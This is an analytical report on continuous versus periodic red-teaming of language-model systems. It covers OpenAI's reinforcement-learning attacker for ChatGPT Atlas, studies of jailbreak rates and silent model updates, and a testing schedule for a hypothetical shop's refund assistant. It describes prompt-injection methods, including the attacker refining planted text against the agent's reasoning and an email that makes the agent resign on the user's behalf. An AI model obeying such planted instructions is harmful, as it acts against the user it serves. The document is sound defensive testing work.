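ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with an agent that views pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf, so any web page, email or shared document the agent reads could contain a prompt injection. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company searches for such attacks and uses them to improve the agent.

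The search begins with an attacker model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning, a method that makes a model more likely to repeat actions that earn a reward. The attacker's goal is to plant text that makes the browser agent complete a harmful task, such as sending an email or making a bank transfer. Such a task can take dozens or even hundreds of steps, and the attacker may receive feedback on whether it succeeded only at the end. OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because it can work with such late and infrequent feedback.

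The attacker can also test a draft by sending the planted text to a simulator, which runs through how the browser agent would respond and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. If the record shows that the agent read the instruction but considered it irrelevant to the user's request, the attacker can rewrite it to seem relevant. The attacker repeats this process several times before settling on a final version.

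OpenAI's attacker can see the agent's full reasoning, which outsiders can't. This improves the company's chances of finding an attack first. It also means that the attacker's success rate, if OpenAI published it, would probably be higher than an outsider's for the same number of attempts.

In one example, the attacker planted an email that told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the planted email, followed it and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI also says that the attacker found strategies that neither its human red teamers nor outsiders had reported.

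OpenAI designs its agents to ask for confirmation before certain important actions, including sending an email. It doesn't say whether the agent in the example asked the user for confirmation. If the test left this safeguard out, the example shows that an attacker could deceive the model, but not that a user of the finished product would have lost their job.

When the search turns up a new class of successful attacks, OpenAI trains new versions of the agent's model against its best attacker, focusing on the attacks that currently work. By 22 December 2025, it had released one such version to all Atlas users. OpenAI also uses the records of successful attacks to improve the safeguards around the model, such as monitoring and the safety instructions in its prompt. If it sees criminals using a new technique, it can imitate the technique and put it through the same process.

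This fits the definition of continuous testing, since the search isn't tied to a date or an event and the discovery of a new class of attacks leads directly to repairs. OpenAI doesn't say how long it took to release the retrained model after finding the new class. It also gives no success rates from before or after the update, so readers can't tell how much safer the agent became.

OpenAI does not describe retesting the agent with an attacker that wasn't used in training. After similar training, Google's Gemini 2.5 resisted most old attacks but remained vulnerable to new ones. OpenAI's approach may work better because its attacker keeps learning while the agent improves. But the agent could become very good at resisting this particular attacker and remain vulnerable to people who use other methods. OpenAI claims only "early promise" and expects that nobody will ever fully solve prompt injection.

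The shop can copy only part of this. It can't retrain a rented model, and training its own attacker would probably cost more than the fraud. But it could leave a ready-made automated attacker running against the staging copy, trying to obtain refunds, and send each confirmed success to whoever maintains the email filter or the refund tool. The developers would have to update the staging copy whenever they change the live assistant, or the attacker could spend weeks finding weaknesses in a version that customers no longer use.

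## What continuous testing adds and what it misses

The argument for continuous testing has four premises: AI systems change often, the changes introduce weaknesses, frequent tests find those weaknesses sooner, and developers therefore fix them sooner. If all four are true, continuous testing shortens exposure time, the period from when a weakness enters the live system until someone fixes it. Even daily testing may make the system little safer if one of the premises is false.

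Publications often recommend continuous testing without measuring its effect. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), for example, points out that a new model or prompt can change a system's behaviour while the application's code stays the same. This is a good reason to test after such a change, but it doesn't show that anyone needs to test every day.

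### How often systems change

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) measured how often suppliers change the models they rent out. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to up to 189 online services, each offering one model, and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first words in the reply. These probabilities always fluctuate a little, but a large and lasting shift suggests that the service has changed.

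The researchers found 37 suspected changes in a combined 42.8 years of observation, an average of 0.86 a year per service. The rate ranged from 2.2 a year at the hosting company Fireworks to zero at OpenAI. No provider confirmed any specific change, and the method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. They also counted only large shifts, so they may have missed small ones.

Continuous testing may be the only way a customer learns that a model has changed. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that offer their own models. All nine give their models dated or numbered names, but none publishes enough for an outsider to verify that the model it serves is the one in its safety report. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" from May 2024 while replacing the model behind it several times. Companies can also change filters, system prompts or the rules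 for which model answers a request without changing the model's name.

The shop probably changes its assistant far more often than its supplier does, since staff may edit the system prompt every week. But the shop knows about these edits and can test each one. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic gates that block an update until it passes safety tests. A gate would work for the shop's edits and for any new model version the shop chooses to adopt, but it can't stop unannounced changes by the supplier.

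Daily checks are most useful for catching a supplier's unannounced changes, and they can be very cheap. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that checking one service every hour with their method would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with 332 dollars for a benchmark-based method. However, only 23 per cent of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return the probabilities their method needs.

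### Whether changes bring weaknesses

A newer model can be easier to attack than the one it replaces. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tried 7,826 harmful requests on three Anthropic models, using two kinds of automated attack. Five other models judged the apparent successes, and an attack counted only if at least four agreed. The success rate was 5.76 per cent for Opus 4.8, 2.72 per cent for Fable 5 and 8.19 per cent for the newer Fable 5.1.

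Most of the rise between the two Fable models came from requests that an attacker model had reworded once to be more persuasive. These worked 0.42 per cent of the time on Fable 5 and 7.63 per cent on Fable 5.1. But Franco used a different attacker model for Fable 5.1, so a better attacker may explain part of the rise. His laboratory develops the testing tool.

An update can also change which attacks work. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compares models from the same training run that then received different safety data. On 2,000 prompts from the WildJailbreak collection, the prompts that broke one model only weakly predicted those that broke the other (correlation 0.39). For models from separate runs with the same safety data, the correlation was 0.85. Yet on 1,212 jailbreaks written by people, changing the safety data made no such difference. A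 stored suite of attacks might therefore miss an update's effects because of where the attacks came from. The result covers only three base models and one alternative set of safety data.

Model updates often improve safety, but not always. *JailMeter* (2026) reports lower attack success rates for newer models in the Llama and GPT families, while *PandaGuard* (2025) finds that Qwen3 can be less safe than the older Qwen2.5. Nobody can tell in advance whether an update will make a model safer, so each one should be tested.

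A system can also become easier to attack without changing. *PrompTrend* (2025) describes people discovering and discussing new attacks every day on Reddit and Discord. An attack posted tonight may work on an assistant that the shop last changed in spring. Testing only after changes would miss it, and so would replaying old emails every night.

### The delay before detection

Suppose testers run a test every T days, and each test has the same chance d of finding a given weakness, whatever earlier tests missed. A weakness can enter at any time between two tests, so the first test comes T/2 days later on average. Finding the weakness takes 1/d tests on average, so 1/d − 1 tests miss it first, and each miss adds T days. The mean delay before detection is therefore T/2 + T(1/d − 1), or T(1/d − 1/2).

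A yearly test that finds 80 per cent of weaknesses has d = 0.8, which gives a mean delay of 365 × 0.75, or about 274 days. Running the same test every six months halves this to 137 days. A daily test with only a 1 per cent chance of finding the weakness has a mean delay of 99.5 days, shorter than either. A daily test would need a 0.36 per cent chance to match the yearly one.

The formula overstates the benefit of running a fixed suite frequently, because it assumes that each test has another chance of finding a weakness missed before. Suppose the shop's nightly suite covers 30 per cent of the weaknesses that enter the assistant. It finds those within a day, or after half a day on average, and never finds the other 70 per cent. Setting d = 0.3 in the formula would instead give a mean delay of less than three days for all of them.

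If the shop also holds the yearly exercise, the 70 per cent that the nightly suite misses wait until then. The combined mean delay is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 274, or about 192 days. The nightly suite therefore reduces the mean delay by less than a third, whereas a second exercise each year would halve it without any suite.

Human testers can have the same problem. If the same people overlook the same kinds of weakness every year, the second exercise has much less than an 80 per cent chance of finding what the first one missed, so the formula also overestimates what human testers will find.

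An automated attacker that writes new attacks comes closer to having a new chance of finding a weakness each day. Suppose it can find a further 30 per cent of weaknesses, with a 1 per cent chance of finding each one on any given day. The yearly exercise would find some of these first, so their mean delay would be about 78 days. The overall mean would fall from 192 days to about 133. Most of the remaining delay would come from the 40 per cent of weaknesses that only people can find.

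All these tests look for weaknesses that are already live. Testing a change before release can prevent exposure altogether. If it catches half of the weaknesses that changes introduce, the mean delay for such weaknesses could fall by half, counting the caught ones as zero. The real benefit would probably be smaller, since the weaknesses it misses are likely to be harder to find later too.

### From detection to repair

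Exposure time also includes the time taken to repair a weakness. If repairs take 30 days, the mean exposure time is about 304 days for a weakness that only the yearly exercise can find, and 30.5 days for one that the nightly suite covers. Almost all of those 30.5 days are spent on the repair, so faster repairs would help much more than running the suite every hour, which would make hardly any difference.

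Continuous testing can slow repairs by producing findings faster than developers can fix them. Suppose a larger company confirms 12 findings a week and fixes 8. The backlog grows by 4 a week and reaches 208 after a year. If the developers work through it in order, a new finding then waits 26 weeks for a fix, even if testing caught the weakness on the day it appeared.

A backlog of 208 findings isn't necessarily alarming. If 3 of the 12 weekly findings are severe and the developers always fix those first, only minor findings pile up. Several findings may also share a cause that one repair can remove, and emergency measures can limit the harm until repairs are made. But the company needs people to judge severity, identify shared causes and choose emergency measures, and a new testing tool doesn't provide those people.

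Quick repairs may also leave the main problem in place. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reports that OpenAI is optimistic that a "rapid response loop" can keep reducing the risk to its browser agent. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security replied that red teaming can catch obvious failures but doesn't change the underlying problem, because it remains unclear what these systems are allowed to do and whose instructions they should follow. In the refund assistant example, the shop could block a new fraudulent email every day, but making the refund tool check the order would address the underlying weakness.

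### Evidence from ordinary software

No published study appears to compare continuous and periodic testing of the same AI system. The closest measurements come from ordinary software, so they are only an analogy. In fuzzing, a program sends huge numbers of random or malformed inputs to another program to see whether it crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz service does this for more than 1,300 open-source projects, by default in daily sessions of about ten minutes.

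Keller, Meyers and Meneely (2023), in *What Happens When We Fuzz?*, studied bugs that the service had reported by March 2022. The median time from a bug entering the code to its repair was 324 days, but developers typically fixed a bug 2 days after the service detected it. So most of the exposure came before detection, even with daily tests. The 2-day figure covers only bugs that developers fixed, which makes them look faster than they were.

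Daily fuzzing could not have caught all these bugs early, because 47 per cent of those the researchers could trace were older than the project's use of the service. An earlier study by Ding and Le Goues, based on the service's own records, found a median of only 5 days to detection. *Raise or Check?* (Kato, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) also cites work showing that the service finds most regressions (faults that a change introduces into something that used to work) within a week. Daily fuzzing therefore seems to find some new bugs quickly and leave others hidden for a long time, much as the shop's nightly suite would.

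Keller and colleagues compare their result with a study of security bugs in other projects, which found a typical lifespan of 438 days. For OSS-Fuzz, the median of the projects' median lifespans is 303.5 days. This suggests that fuzzing helps, but the two studies covered different projects and types of bug, and neither figure includes bugs that nobody has found yet. In projects with known vulnerabilities, only 9.2 per cent of the bugs found by fuzzing were of the same type as one of those vulnerabilities, so OSS-Fuzz mostly finds other kinds of problem.

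*Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions in 878 projects. The first session found a bug in 36 per cent of projects and the second in 20 per cent. The rate first fell below 5 per cent in the 26th session and then settled at a median of 2.19 per cent. At that rate, a project with one session a day would get new bug reports on about eight days a year. Daily testing remained useful because developers kept changing the code and the fuzzer kept reaching new parts of it.

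Some evidence also supports testing more after risky changes. Kato and colleagues trained a model to predict on which days a project's developers had introduced a vulnerability, then simulated extra fuzzing on the days it rated as risky. The best strategy needed about 92 extra sessions for each vulnerability it detected, compared with 172 for a strategy that ignored the predictions. This was a simulation, so real projects might not save as much.

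AI testing is likely to be harder than fuzzing. A crash is usually easy to recognise and reproduce, but a grader can misjudge a model's reply, and an attack that worked once may fail the next time. Open-source developers can also repair their own code, while the shop can't repair its supplier's model. The OSS-Fuzz figures therefore probably overstate how fast an organisation would confirm and fix AI findings.

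### The case for periodic exercises

Periodic exercises give people time to attack a system in depth. A tester with five days can learn how order notes reach the database, combine two small weaknesses and follow up a strange reply. The same 40 hours spread over a continuous programme, at one hour a week, would be less useful because the tester would spend much of each hour remembering where they had stopped.

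Exercises also make it easier to bring in new testers, who are more likely than the old ones to find what earlier tests missed. The shop could rotate the attacker models in its continuous tests too, but different models may have been trained on much the same published attacks. Independent testing is also usually done as an exercise. An outside firm can attack the assistant for a week and leave, but if it ran the tests every day, it would soon depend on the shop for regular income.

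A fixed exercise also provides a point of comparison, which is harder to maintain in a continuous programme because the attacks keep changing. The testers could easily leave one part of the programme unchanged, but the developers will gradually adapt to attacks they see every night. A comparison set used only once a year stays useful for longer.

Auditors should want both dated reports and continuous test logs. A dated report on a named version is easier to check than thousands of nightly results, but an organisation that knows the date of its exercise can postpone risky changes and put its best staff on duty that week. Continuous logs make this harder, because an auditor can choose any day of the year and ask what the tests found and what happened next.

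Critics usually say that exercises are slow and expensive. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, argue that manual red teaming takes too much time and skill to repeat often. They work for the technology services company Infosys and offer no measurements of their own to support this claim. Dheekonda and colleagues, who sell automated testing, argue that repeated safety training still leaves models open to new attacks, so testing should be continuous and automated. Their case study of one model doesn't show what repeating the tests would add.

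*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) criticises red teaming as "intrinsically episodic" and limited to threats someone has anticipated. Running the tests every night would address the first criticism but not the second, because someone still chooses the tests' goals. The paper recommends live monitoring, which can reveal unexpected behaviour in real use, though the damage may have begun by then.

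### Cost and false alarms

As a rough calculation, suppose fraudsters try to exploit a weakness ten times a day, 2 per cent of attempts succeed and each success costs the shop 200 dollars. Each live weakness then costs 40 dollars a day. By reducing the mean delay from 274 to 192 days, the nightly suite saves about 3,300 dollars per weakness. A second yearly exercise saves about 5,500.

The suite sends 50 emails a night, or 18,250 a year, which would cost 365 dollars at 2 cents each. A five-day exercise with two testers, each charging 1,000 dollars a day, would cost 10,000 dollars. With two new weaknesses a year, the suite saves about 6,600 dollars and the second exercise about 11,000, so the exercise barely pays for itself. The calculation leaves out the time staff spend on the suite's alerts and any leaked addresses. People are more likely than a fixed suite to find a new way to cause a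 leak.

False alarms can make continuous testing take up a lot of staff time. Franco's panel of five judges confirmed 93.8 per cent of the successes reported by one set of automated attacks, but only 15.5 per cent of those reported by another. If an automated attacker reports 100 successes a week and a person takes 15 minutes to check each one, checking them all takes 25 hours. At the lower confirmation rate, about 21 of those hours go on false alarms. Reviewers who spend this much time on false alarms may start closing reports without reading them.

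A panel of judges can do some of the checking, but the judges may disagree. Franco's strictest judge rated 20 per cent of the reported successes as harmful, while the other four rated 58 to 67 per cent as harmful. A team that relied on the strictest judge alone would have little to check but might miss real attacks.

The opposite problem is a nightly test that almost never raises an alarm. Franco also tried fixed disguises, such as encoded text and role-play, about 47,000 times on each of two models. These disguises worked on at most 0.17 per cent of attempts, while the best adaptive attack worked on 8.5 per cent of requests to Opus 4.8. A test suite of old disguises would therefore make Opus 4.8 look almost perfectly safe. Developers can also make a model look safer than it is by tuning their filters to a test suite.

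The shop should therefore not judge its continuous tests by how many attacks they run or how many fail. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests better measures, including how many different weaknesses are confirmed per unit of time, how much new attacks differ from known ones, and the share of false alarms in a sample that experts check.

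### A year's schedule for the refund assistant

The shop can afford two full exercises a year and has one developer who can spend a day a week on findings. Its busiest months are November and December, when a weakness would cost the most and staff have the least time to fix it.

| When | Kind | What the shop does | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every night | Continuous | Sends the 50 stored emails to the staging copy and alerts a developer if three or more succeed | This is a cheap way to notice a silent change of model or a broken filter |
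| Every night | Continuous | Lets an automated attacker make 200 new attempts on the staging copy, with a different goal each week | The attacker can find wordings outside the suite, and the limit keeps false alarms manageable |
| Before an edit to the system prompt or a filter goes live | Change-triggered | Runs the stored attacks ten times each, 20 new attacks and 100 harmless emails on the old and new versions | An automatic test can prevent exposure without delaying small edits for days |
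| Before a new model, tool or wider permission goes live | Change-triggered | Adds at least two days of human testing and adaptive attacks | A large change can create weaknesses that no stored attack covers |
| Within a working day of an incident or a relevant new attack | Change-triggered | Tries the attack and several variants | Criminals may already be using it |
| March | Periodic | Holds a five-day exercise with its own testers and one person who has never worked on the assistant | Staff know the system well, and the newcomer may question what they take for granted |
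| September | Periodic | Hires an outside firm for five days, which also repeats a comparison set from the previous September | The shop gets an independent report, a yearly comparison and time for repairs before November |

*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends testing every update on both a permanent set of requests and a fresh one, and the tests before small edits follow this advice. The paper also suggests measuring the share of requests for which the old and new versions choose different outcomes. For the refund assistant, the outcomes are paying, refusing and passing the email to staff. If 12 of 600 emails get a different outcome, the share is 2 per cent and a developer reads those 12. Some outcomes will differ by chance, so the shop should also run the old version twice and count how often the outcomes differ. The shop needs a separate check for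 leaked addresses, because a reply can refuse a refund and still reveal where someone lives.

The schedule also needs a rule for backlogs. When more than ten confirmed findings are open, the testers stop reporting new minor ones and help with retests instead. They keep looking for severe weaknesses, because the shop can respond within hours by requiring staff approval for every refund, even if the full repair takes weeks.

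Under the earlier assumptions about the suite and the attacker, two exercises a year would give a mean delay before detection of about 73 days, not counting the weaknesses that tests catch before release. About three quarters of that delay would come from the 40 per cent of weaknesses that only people can find. These percentages are invented, but the shop can start to replace them with its own. After each exercise, the testers can count how many of the weaknesses they found had already shown up in the nightly tests. If one in ten had, rather than six in ten, the shop should improve the nightly attacks or pay for more human testing.
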